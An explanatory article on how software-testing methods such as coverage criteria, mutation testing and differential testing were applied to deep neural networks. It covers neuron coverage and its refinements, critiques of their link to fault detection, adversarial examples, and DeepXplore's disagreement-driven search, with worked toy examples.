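# Software-engineering test methods for deep neural networks and their critics

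## How software is tested, and what changes when the program is learned

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are correct. Over several decades, software engineers developed methods for choosing inputs, judging outputs and measuring how thorough the testing was. From 2017 on, they applied these methods to deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Early tools found thousands of errors in networks for driving, image recognition and malware detection. Critics soon questioned whether the measures behind those tools were closely related to errors, and whether the generated inputs made sense. This section describes the ordinary methods first, because the argument is hard to follow without them.

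### Testing a program that somebody wrote

A theatre charges 10 euros a ticket. Buyers under twelve pay half, and an order of fifty tickets or more gets a tenth off. A programmer writes:

```
def total(age, tickets):
    price = 10 * tickets
    if age < 12:
        price = price * 0.5
    if tickets >= 50:
        price = price * 0.09
    return price
```

The factor 0.09 is a typo for 0.9. An adult who orders sixty tickets pays 54 euros instead of 540. Few people order that many, so the program can run for months before anyone notices the error.

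A *test suite* is the set of inputs a tester runs the program on. Suppose it holds two orders, an adult buying two tickets and an eight-year-old buying one. The program returns the right totals, 20 and 5 euros. To know this, the tester needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the output for a given input is correct. Here, the theatre's price list is enough.

A *coverage criterion* specifies which parts of a program a test suite must exercise, and so provides a measure of how much the suite has exercised. *Statement coverage* is the share of executable statements that the suite runs. Here it runs five of the six, or 83%. *Branch coverage* is the share of outcomes of the program's decisions that the suite produces. The two decisions here have two outcomes each, and the suite takes three of these four branches. A single order of sixty tickets by the eight-year-old would run all six statements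 but take only two of the four branches, because neither condition would be false.

Both figures show the tester that the group discount is untested, but they are less informative once they reach 100%. Suppose the programmer corrects the factor but has also typed `>` where `>=` belongs. Adding an adult's order of sixty tickets to the suite now gives full statement and branch coverage and three correct totals, yet an order of exactly fifty still costs 500 euros instead of 450. Random inputs are unlikely to hit such values. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which brought coverage to neural networks, gives the example of a program that misbehaves only on the input `0xdeadbeef`, one of some 4.3 billion 32-bit values.

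Engineers have several ways to go further. In *fuzzing*, a tool generates many mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program, such as the first order large enough for the group discount. *Differential testing* runs several programs built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. *Metamorphic testing* checks a rule about how the output should change with the input. For example, doubling an order should never lower the total, so charging 300 euros for thirty tickets and 54 for sixty breaks the rule, whatever the correct prices are. *Mutation testing* evaluates the test suite itself. The engineer makes copies of the program, each with one deliberate defect, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and counts how many of these *mutants* the suite "kills" by failing at least one test.

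Differential and metamorphic testing exist because testers rarely have a list of correct outputs to check against. The difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones for any generated input is called the *oracle problem*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues regarded it as a bottleneck for automation, because tools that generate inputs had improved a great deal without matching progress on checking the results. They traced the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and sorted 694 publications from then until 2012 by where the oracle came from. A formal specification is the best source where one exists. Without one, testers compare independent versions, check metamorphic relations, look for obvious symptoms such as a crash, or ask a person. Davis and Weyuker had already described the hard case of "non-testable" programs, which people write because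 nobody knows the answer. They proposed checking these against a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version produced independently. Such substitutes can miss errors, since two teams can make the same mistake, and a ticket program that charged everybody double would still pass the doubling rule.

### A program that comes out of training

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, described the change as a shift from deduction to induction, because a learning algorithm now infers from examples the rules that programmers used to write. In a neural network, those rules take the form of numbers.

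The basic unit of a neural network, the *neuron*, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. The first layer holds the input, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Next come the hidden layers, of which a deep network has many, and each works on the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, often a probability for each class of object.

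A toy version with two pixels, two hidden neurons and one output fits on three lines:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ − h₂

A positive y means "car" and a negative y means "face". A picture with brightness values 0.52 and 0.50 gives activations of 0.54 and 0.48, so y is 0.06 and the answer is "car". The formulas contain no rules about wheels or noses. Everything the network can do is encoded in its weights (2, −1 and so on), and real networks have millions of weights or more.

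An algorithm sets these weights. Developers collect *training data*, examples with the right answer attached, and define a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from those answers. The algorithm then changes all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers use a second set of examples to choose settings such as the number of layers, and keep a third, the *held-out test set*, out of training entirely. They usually judge a network by the share of the test set it answers correctly. LeNet-5, a small network of 268 neurons for reading handwritten digits, scored 98.96% on 10,000 held-out images when Pei and colleagues tested it, so it got about a hundred wrong.

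A held-out test set is a test suite with its oracle supplied, since a person has labelled every image. But labels cost money, and the score applies only to inputs like those collected. Ben Braiek and Khomh stressed that the procedure assumes representative data. They also pointed out that there is no oracle for the weights. A reviewer can see that 0.09 is wrong in the ticket program but can't judge a single weight in a trained network that way.

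### Adversarial examples

The calculus used in training can also compute the *gradient of the output with respect to the input*, which lists how fast the output rises when each input number increases slightly and the weights stay fixed. Both hidden neurons in the toy network are active near the picture above, so y equals 3x₁ − 3x₂ there and the gradient is (3, −3). Darkening the first pixel by 0.02 and brightening the second by 0.02 lowers y by 0.12, to −0.06. The network now classifies the picture as "face", although no person could tell it from the original.

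This is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, usually by following the network's gradient. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the standard definition in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For an input x with correct class c\*, an attacker looks for a change δ, of size less than a small bound ε, that makes the network assign x + δ to a class other than c\*. A common measure of size is the largest change to any one pixel value, with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The bound also settles the oracle problem for these inputs, because the original picture's label still holds if the change is too small to matter to a person.

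Such small changes can have a large effect partly because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the output changes by 0.01 for each unit change in any one number, shifting all of them by 8/255 in the unfavourable direction changes it by about 0.96, enough to overturn many decisions. Salvatore and colleagues add a geometric explanation. They estimated that the images one ordinary network confidently assigned to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with ten to twenty for natural photographs of such a class. If so, almost any image is close to one that the network would confidently label "cat".

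*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which no successful δ exists within the bound. Researchers estimate it by running several attacks and counting the images on which all of them fail, so their figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The network just mentioned had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, raises robust accuracy considerably but still leaves it below ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists Swin-L, a strong adversarially trained network, at 79.7% on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection and 62.3% under attack, with a bound of 4/255.

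A network that resists small changes does not necessarily draw its categories where people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two candidate classes. A given network's answers matched individual participants' answers about half the time, as expected by chance, on images built to make it disagree with another network. The majority view of the other participants matched an individual's answer more than 85% of the time. Because the images were selected for disagreement, these figures are weak evidence about everyday accuracy, but they do show that failures remain outside the small neighbourhoods that robust accuracy covers.

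### Code coverage of a network

A tester who brings statement coverage to such a program gets a perfect score at once. In Python the toy network comes down to this:

```
def network(x):
    h = relu(W1 @ x + b1)
    return W2 @ h + b2
```

The `@` operator multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The code has no `if`, so every picture runs both lines, and a single picture is enough for 100% line coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the answers worthless but leave the coverage unchanged.

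Pei and colleagues confirmed this on fifteen networks, three for each of five data sets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, driving footage, PDF files and Android apps. Ten randomly picked test inputs were enough to execute every line of each network's Python code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. The same ten inputs achieved much lower *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite. It ranged from 0.3% for a large ImageNet network to 33.1% for one of the handwritten-digit networks.

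DeepXplore concluded that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure than line coverage of how comprehensive a test is. Its experiment showed that line coverage cannot distinguish between test suites when every suite scores 100%, although it keeps its ordinary value for the code that loads and cleans the data, where programmers make ordinary mistakes. The experiment did not show that neuron coverage is related to finding errors, since a measure can vary between suites without being related to finding errors. The case for neuron coverage relied heavily on the analogy with code coverage, and on the belief that code coverage tracks the ability to find faults in ordinary software.

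### The dispute over coverage in ordinary software

The belief that higher coverage makes a test suite more effective was in doubt three years before anyone applied it to neural networks. Textbooks recommended coverage, and the US aviation standard DO-178B required a demanding form of it for the most critical aircraft software. But in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) suspected that earlier studies had confused the effect of coverage with that of suite size. Adding tests to a suite raises both its coverage and the number of faults it finds, so the two would rise together even if coverage contributed nothing.

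To separate them, they took five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew random suites of fixed size from the developers' tests: 1,000 suites of three tests, 1,000 of ten, then thirty, a hundred and so on, for 31,000 in all. They measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter variant. They estimated fault detection by the share of mutants killed, excluding mutants that the complete suite missed. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the suite with more coverage always kills more mutants and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

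When suite size was ignored, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. It was always lower among suites of equal size, but the drop varied widely. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to nearly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. Stricter types of coverage did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested code and to stop treating a fixed percentage as a target.

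Part of the drop comes from how they scored the suites. Besides the plain share of mutants killed, they used a normalised score, which counts only mutants in code that the suite had run. This score excludes the most direct benefit of coverage, which is reaching the faulty line. The correlations were generally low with the normalised score and moderate with the plain one.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, reported a more favourable result. It compared projects with one another instead of comparing many suites for one project, because a developer normally has only one suite to judge. Across a large set of open-source programs, statement coverage predicted mutant kills best, ahead of branch and path coverage.

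Gopinath and Holmes later worked with Chen and others on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which rejected the method of drawing random suites of fixed size. They argued that developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a defect, and the number of tests follows from that. They also argued that size and coverage are so closely correlated that holding one constant is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection, whatever the causes are. They identified a further statistical problem in studies that measure whether a suite catches one particular fault. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests exposed a real fault, so a random tenth of all the tests would catch it 91% of the time. With so many suites succeeding, even a perfect predictor of success cannot have a correlation above 0.56. This problem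 applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who had correlated coverage with the share of many mutants that a suite detected.

Chen and colleagues ran a different comparison on 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order, kept each one that added coverage, and compared the resulting sets with purely random sets of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. However, coverage reached its maximum early. When the researchers reduced a fault-detecting suite to a smaller one that still had full coverage, it lost much of its ability to detect the fault, whereas suites reduced so that they still killed the same mutants mostly kept that ability. These results suggest that coverage is a decent guide to which test to add next, but a poor measure of whether a finished suite will catch faults.

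The dispute over coverage carried over to neural networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cited Inozemtseva and Holmes as a precedent for their own scepticism and warned against making high neuron coverage the goal when generating tests.

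## Neuron coverage and the criteria refined from it

For Pei and colleagues, a neuron counts towards neuron coverage once a single input activates it, that is, raises its output above a threshold t. With N for the set of neurons, T for the suite and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x, the formula is:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in their paper has "for all x" where this one has "for some x", and Harel-Canada and colleagues reprinted it unchanged. The "for all" must be a slip, because elsewhere the paper describes a neuron as covered once a single input activates it. Read literally, the printed formula counts a neuron only if every test input activates it, so adding a test can never raise coverage. In the toy network of the previous section, a picture with brightness values 0.9 and 0.1 gives hidden activations of 1.7 and 0, and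 its mirror image gives 0 and 1.7. Each picture activates a different hidden neuron, so at threshold 0 the two together have a coverage of 100% under "for some" and 0% under "for all".

Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons, five hidden and one output. For one input, four of the six activations exceed 0, so coverage at threshold 0 is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 0.17.

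The threshold matters even more in large networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of 100-image test suites on eight networks. In DenseNet121, an image classifier with 121 layers, coverage fell from 96.5% at threshold 0 to 12.9% at 0.2, 1.2% at 0.5 and 0.16% at 0.75. The threshold also affects how the networks rank. A ten-layer digit classifier scored lower than DenseNet121 at threshold 0 (78.5%) but higher at 0.75 (0.89%). Pei and colleagues themselves used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

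Because some layers produce much larger numbers than others, Pei and colleagues rescaled the activations where necessary. For each input, they subtracted the smallest output in a layer and divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest, so that every layer ran from 0 to 1. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected that the same rescaled value can represent different outputs on different inputs. Outputs of 0, 1 and 4 on one picture and 0, 10 and 40 on another both become 0, 0.25 and 1, although the second set is ten times as large. The largest output also becomes 1 for every picture, so nearly any input covers at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1.

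They also objected to using one threshold for all neurons. A single threshold can count a neuron with a high, nearly constant output as covered by every input, and a neuron with a low average output as covered by none.

### Measuring each neuron against its own range

Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with a range for each neuron. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs. They called this range the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

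*k-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal slices and measures the share of all slices that the suite reaches:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (slices of neuron n that some x ∈ T reaches) / (k × |N|)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the suite three inputs:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Range on the training data | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
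| Output for input 2 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Output for input 3 | 12 | 1.9 |

With k = 5, A's slices are 2 wide and B's are 0.4 wide. Input 1 falls in A's first slice, input 2 falls in its second, and input 3 is above A's range, so it falls in none. For B, inputs 1 and 2 both fall in the first slice and input 3 falls in the fifth. The suite covers four of the ten slices, so KMNC is 40%.

The overshoot counts towards two other criteria. *Neuron boundary coverage* is the share of corner-case regions that the suite reaches. Each neuron has one such region below its range and one above. Here the suite reaches one of four, or 25%. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper regions, so it is one of two, or 50%. With ReLU, full boundary coverage is usually impossible because a neuron that output zero on some training input has a lower bound of zero, and its output can't be negative.

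*Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. If a network's only layer has two neurons, A and B, and A is the more active for every input, top-1 coverage is 50%. Ma and colleagues also counted *top-k patterns*, the number of different combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer, taken across all layers.

They tried the criteria on three small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) and two large networks that classify photographs from ImageNet (VGG-19 and ResNet-50). They measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then used each of four attacks (FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner) to generate an equally large set of adversarial examples. They added one set at a time to the ordinary images and measured coverage again. JSMA did not run successfully on the two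 large networks.

Coverage generally rose. On LeNet-4, adding the JSMA images raised KMNC with 10,000 slices from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and top-1 coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%. Plain neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary and adversarial images, which Ma and colleagues considered a weakness. They concluded that raising coverage under their own criteria could improve fault detection to some extent, but acknowledged that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects have been found.

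The experiment does not show that errors caused the rise, because each adversarial set also doubled the suite, and none of these measures can fall when a suite gains inputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review from 2026, lists this property, monotonicity, among the core principles of coverage criteria. A fair comparison would have added the same number of correctly classified images. The pattern counts show how strongly suite size can affect the result. On ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, and adding 5,000 FGSM images brought the count to 9,998. Nearly every image had its own pattern, so the count was almost the same as the number of images.

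The Carlini-Wagner results are even harder to explain as an effect of errors. Ma and colleagues called this attack arguably the most effective for the amount of distortion it adds. Yet on VGG-19 its images raised boundary coverage only from 2.8% to 2.9%, whereas the FGSM images raised it to 8.7%. On LeNet-5, the Carlini-Wagner images left strong activation coverage unchanged at 14.9%. Ma and colleagues suggested that the attack makes smaller changes, which disturb the network's internal behaviour less. If so, these two criteria depend more on the size of the disturbance than on whether the answer is correct. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, likewise attributed the apparent success of coverage to the adversarial search that produced the inputs.

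### Adapting the avionics criterion

The criteria so far measure neurons one at a time or pick out the most active ones. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues wanted tests to exercise the effect of one neuron on another. They started from *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which the aviation standard DO-178C requires for critical software. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

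Suppose the theatre gives a discount to buyers who are under twelve or students, except at premieres. Four orders are enough:

| Under twelve | Student | Not a premiere | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two orders already produce both outcomes and both values of every condition. But all three conditions change between them, so a tester can't tell which one changed the outcome. Three other pairs differ in one condition each, and the outcome changes in all three. The second and third orders differ only in the buyer's age, the third and fourth only in student status, and the first and fourth only in the premiere.

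Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions. They record whether the weighted sum entering each neuron is negative or not, since ReLU passes on the sum in one case and zero in the other. *Sign-sign coverage* requires, for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, two inputs between which the earlier neuron changes sign, every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the later neuron changes sign. (A group of neurons can take the place of a single one.)

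Sun and colleagues' own example shows how far sign-sign coverage is from MC/DC. Two inputs, (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), give the three neurons of a hidden layer sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the first input and −1, 2 and −1 for the second. Zero counts as positive, so only the first neuron changes sign. A neuron in the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2, −7 and 1, and its sum goes from 0.8 to −14. The two neurons that change sign therefore count as a covered pair, and Sun and colleagues take such a result as evidence that the first independently affects the second. But silencing the first neuron alone would lower the later neuron's sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The sum falls to −14 because the output of the hidden layer's second neuron rises from 0 to 2 without a change of sign. Sign-sign coverage holds the signs of the other neurons in the layer fixed but lets their outputs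 vary, and those outputs also contribute to the next layer's sums.

Three companion criteria deal with changes of value. *Value-sign coverage* requires the later neuron to change sign because values in the earlier layer shift, though no neuron in that layer changes sign. *Sign-value coverage* requires one earlier neuron to change sign and the later one to keep its sign but change a lot in value, for example from 12 to 2.1. *Value-value coverage* requires large changes in value without any changes of sign. The tester decides what counts as large, so these criteria again depend on arbitrary thresholds. Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage, and called these choices experimental.

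They generated tests for ten digit classifiers and reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Of the test pairs, 5.8% to 18.9% were adversarial examples. According to *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 journal version of the work, full coverage of this kind is harder to reach than full neuron coverage, for which a few training images can be enough.

Criterion A *subsumes* criterion B if every test suite that fully satisfies A also fully satisfies B. Sun and colleagues proved most of the relations below, and the one for boundary coverage follows from the definitions.

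| Full coverage under this criterion | guarantees full coverage under |
|---|---|
| KMNC, with two or more slices | neuron coverage at threshold 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | strong neuron activation coverage |
| Sign-sign or value-sign coverage | neuron coverage at threshold 0 |
| Sign-value or value-value coverage, with a suitable definition of "large" | KMNC and strong neuron activation coverage |
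| Value-sign or value-value coverage, with a suitable definition of "large" | top-k neuron coverage |
| Safety coverage | sign-sign coverage |

Under sign-sign coverage, the later neuron in a pair must change sign between two inputs, so one of those inputs activates it. Under KMNC, for each neuron, some input must reach the top slice of its range, which lies above zero unless the neuron was inactive throughout training. *Safety coverage* requires an input for every combination of active and inactive neurons that the network can produce. It resembles testing every path through a program and is infeasible for large networks, because even 268 neurons allow up to 2²⁶⁸ combinations.

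These relations are of limited use because they hold only for suites with full coverage, and no suite in the *DeepGauge* experiment got above 77.7% on KMNC. A tester can't use them to judge whether 60% on one criterion is better than 80% on another. They also depend on the choice of "a suitable definition". To derive KMNC from sign-value coverage, Sun and colleagues define a large change as landing in a particular slice of the neuron's range, which makes KMNC's requirement part of sign-value coverage. The proof doesn't apply to the factor of 2 that they used in their experiments.

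Other researchers defined coverage differently. DeepCT, which Ma and colleagues summarise, uses combinatorial testing to measure interactions among the neurons of a layer. *NPC* (2022) replaces single neurons with paths through the network that represent its decision logic. Causal criteria require tests to exercise the influence of one part of a network on another, and Sun and colleagues presented theirs as the first to capture this influence. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues base coverage on how much each component matters to the network's behaviour instead of counting all neurons equally. Other criteria measure the spread of activations or their distance from the training data.

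### Whether a neuron is like a statement

The case for testing networks by coverage has three premises:

1. A neuron is to a network what a statement is to a program.
2. Neurons that a suite leaves inactive hide behaviour that nobody has tested.
3. A suite with higher coverage therefore finds more faults.

In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and found that generating inputs for coverage rests on the assumption that coverage is linked to errors. They still listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge, and several experiments since 2019 have found little support for this link. The argument for coverage also has an earlier weakness, which is its comparison of neurons to program statements.

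Pei and colleagues compared neurons to program statements because each transforms the outputs of earlier ones. They added that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the neurons after it. Such a neuron does resemble a statement that never runs. If a programmer replaced that statement with nonsense, every test would still pass. Similarly, if a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every test, changing all its outgoing weights would not affect the results.

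Neuron coverage most closely resembles statement coverage at threshold 0, where it is least informative. At that threshold, the suites of 100 images that Harel-Canada and colleagues used already reached 85.6% on average. In the toy network, the car picture (0.52, 0.50) activates both hidden neurons. The adversarial version (0.50, 0.52), which the network misclassifies as a face, activates the same two and so adds no coverage. A threshold of 0.75 leaves far more room for improvement, but a neuron with an output of 0.7 then counts as uncovered even though it still sends 0.7 times a weight to the next layer. Because that neuron contributes to the answer, changing its outgoing weights could make a test fail, whereas changing an unexecuted statement could not.

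People can also read what a program statement does, and Pei and colleagues needed something similar for neurons. They relied on research suggesting that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, though they conceded in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property. They also compared pairs of digit images in LeNet-5, where an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. So the set of active neurons depends on what the image shows. But different digits still shared more than half of their active neurons, which suggests that the network tells them apart by combinations of neurons.

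Harel-Canada and colleagues pointed to visualisations in which one neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. A photograph of a cat covers that neuron without testing its response to cars. They added that coverage would be a doubtful goal even if every neuron had a single meaning. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both objects covers both neurons, so the test suite need not include an image of either object without the other.

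The example Pei and colleagues used to motivate their measure has the same weakness. They imagined a network with one neuron for noses and one for red, which mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Ordinary test images would seldom reveal this mistake, because red noses are rare. But an image of a pale face and one of a red car cover both neurons, so a test suite can reach full neuron coverage without including a clown. Statement coverage also misses combinations, which is one reason engineers developed stricter criteria for programs.

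A further difficulty concerns the scale of a neuron's output. If somebody multiplies the incoming weights and the constant of a ReLU neuron by a positive number c, its output becomes c times as large for every input, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change exactly. For the second neuron of the toy network and c = 10:

h₂ = max(0, 20x₂ − 10x₁)
y = h₁ − 0.1h₂

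The car picture's activations have changed from 0.54 and 0.48 to 0.54 and 4.8, but y is still 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06. The network computes the same answer as before for every possible picture, yet at threshold 0.5 this picture's coverage has risen from 50% to 100%. Scaling both original activations to a tenth instead would lower it to 0%.

Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two suites. The picture (0.4, 0.1) activates the first neuron to 0.7, and (0.1, 0.4) activates the second to 0.7, so each picture covers 50% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.5. Dividing the second neuron's output by ten leaves the first picture at 50% and drops the second to 0%. Dividing the first neuron's output instead reverses the ranking. Rescaling each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem. Activations of 1, 3 and 4 become 0, 0.67 and 1, so two neurons pass a threshold of 0.5. If the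 third neuron's activation is ten times as large, the rescaled values are 0, 0.05 and 1, and only one neuron passes.

Statement coverage has a similar problem, because a programmer can write the ticket program as one long expression and get 100% coverage from a single order. But programmers normally split a calculation into statements that follow its steps, and reviewers can ask them to. The scale of a hidden neuron, however, is an arbitrary result of training, and nothing in the task makes one scale more correct than another.

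This objection applies to only some of the criteria. Rescaling does not change neuron coverage on raw outputs at threshold 0 or sign-sign coverage, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. It also does not change KMNC, boundary coverage or strong activation coverage, since a neuron's training range scales with its outputs. But it can change top-k coverage. If neuron B's outputs in the earlier table are multiplied by ten, they become 3, 1 and 19, against A's 1, 3.5 and 12. Each neuron is now the most active for at least one input, so top-1 coverage rises from 50% to 100% with the same three inputs and the same answers.

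## Disagreement between networks as a test oracle

Coverage does not measure whether outputs are correct, and a tool that generates thousands of images has no labels for them. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, instead uses differential testing, comparing the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. It changes existing inputs until the networks disagree, and also tries to activate unused neurons.

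### How DeepXplore searches

The search starts from an unlabelled seed input that all the networks assign to the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, at random and looks for a changed version of the seed that j no longer assigns to c, although the others still do. To find it, the tool maximises this objective:

obj(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] (over all networks k except j) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

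Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c for input x. The objective rises when the other networks become more confident of c and when network j becomes less confident. A larger λ₁ gives more weight to the change in j. The last term is the activation of a neuron n that no generated test has yet activated, and λ₂ sets the weight of this coverage term.

DeepXplore computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, as an attacker does to create an adversarial example. It adjusts the gradient so that the change stays plausible, moves the input one step in that direction and runs the networks again. Once network j's answer differs from the others', it stores the input, records which neurons it activated and goes on to the next seed. It cycles through the seeds until the stored inputs reach the tester's coverage target.

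Pei and colleagues wrote three kinds of constraint for images. The first simulates lighting by changing every pixel by the same amount, brightening the image if the gradient's average over all pixels is positive and darkening it if the average is negative. The second confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the lens, and the third imitates dirt with several tiny black patches. For Android apps, the tool may only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so the malicious code keeps working. In the paper's best-known example, a driving network correctly steers left on one picture of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

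A single step is easy to follow with two small classifiers. Network A is the toy network from the first section, and network B has learned different weights:

y_A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)
y_B = max(0, 2x₁) − max(0, x₂ + 0.65)

A positive score again means "car" and a negative one "face". This example uses scores instead of probabilities to keep the arithmetic short. For a seed with brightness values 0.6 and 0.5, y_A is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and y_B is 1.2 − 1.15 = 0.05, so both networks classify it as "car". Suppose DeepXplore picks B as the network to change, with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.1. A's second neuron has an activation of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.45, so it is still inactive and can serve as neuron n.

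Near this picture, the gradients of y_A, y_B and the neuron are (3, −3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

(3, −3) − 2 · (2, −1) + 0.1 · (−1, 2) = (−1.1, −0.8)

Its average is negative, so the lighting constraint darkens both pixels. With a step size of 0.1, the new picture is (0.5, 0.4). y_A is still 0.3, but y_B is now 1.0 − 1.05 = −0.05. Network A outputs "car" and network B outputs "face", so DeepXplore stores the picture.

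The two aims can conflict. The step moved the chosen neuron further from its threshold, from 0.4 to 0.3. With λ₂ = 3, the gradient would be (−4, 5) and the picture would get brighter instead. At (0.7, 0.6) the neuron reaches 0.5 and counts as active, but both networks still classify the picture as a car, so there is nothing to store.

The coverage term can also have no effect when the neurons are ReLUs and the threshold is 0, the setting in the paper's main runs. A neuron whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero for every nearby input, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the search.

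### What the search found

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on their fifteen networks with 2,000 random seeds per run. For images, they allowed only changes in brightness.

| Data set | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Driving footage | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | 2,000 for each network |

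An ordinary laptop took about a second on average to find each disagreement. The generated inputs covered about a third more neurons than the same number of random test inputs or adversarial examples.

In a separate experiment on the digits, Pei and colleagues tested how much the coverage term contributes by running the search three times with it (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0), at a threshold of 0.25. They measured "diversity" as the sum of all pixel changes between a generated image and its seed, averaged over the images.

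| Run | Diversity without and with the term | Neuron coverage | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Adding the coverage term raised coverage by about one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade. They argued that a raw count isn't very informative, since anyone can produce many disagreements with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one of them. That objection is fair, but it also applies to their diversity measure, which compares each image with its own seed and not with the other generated images. Since only the brightness could change, a higher figure means that the brightness changed more, which doesn't show that the images exposed a wider range of mistakes.

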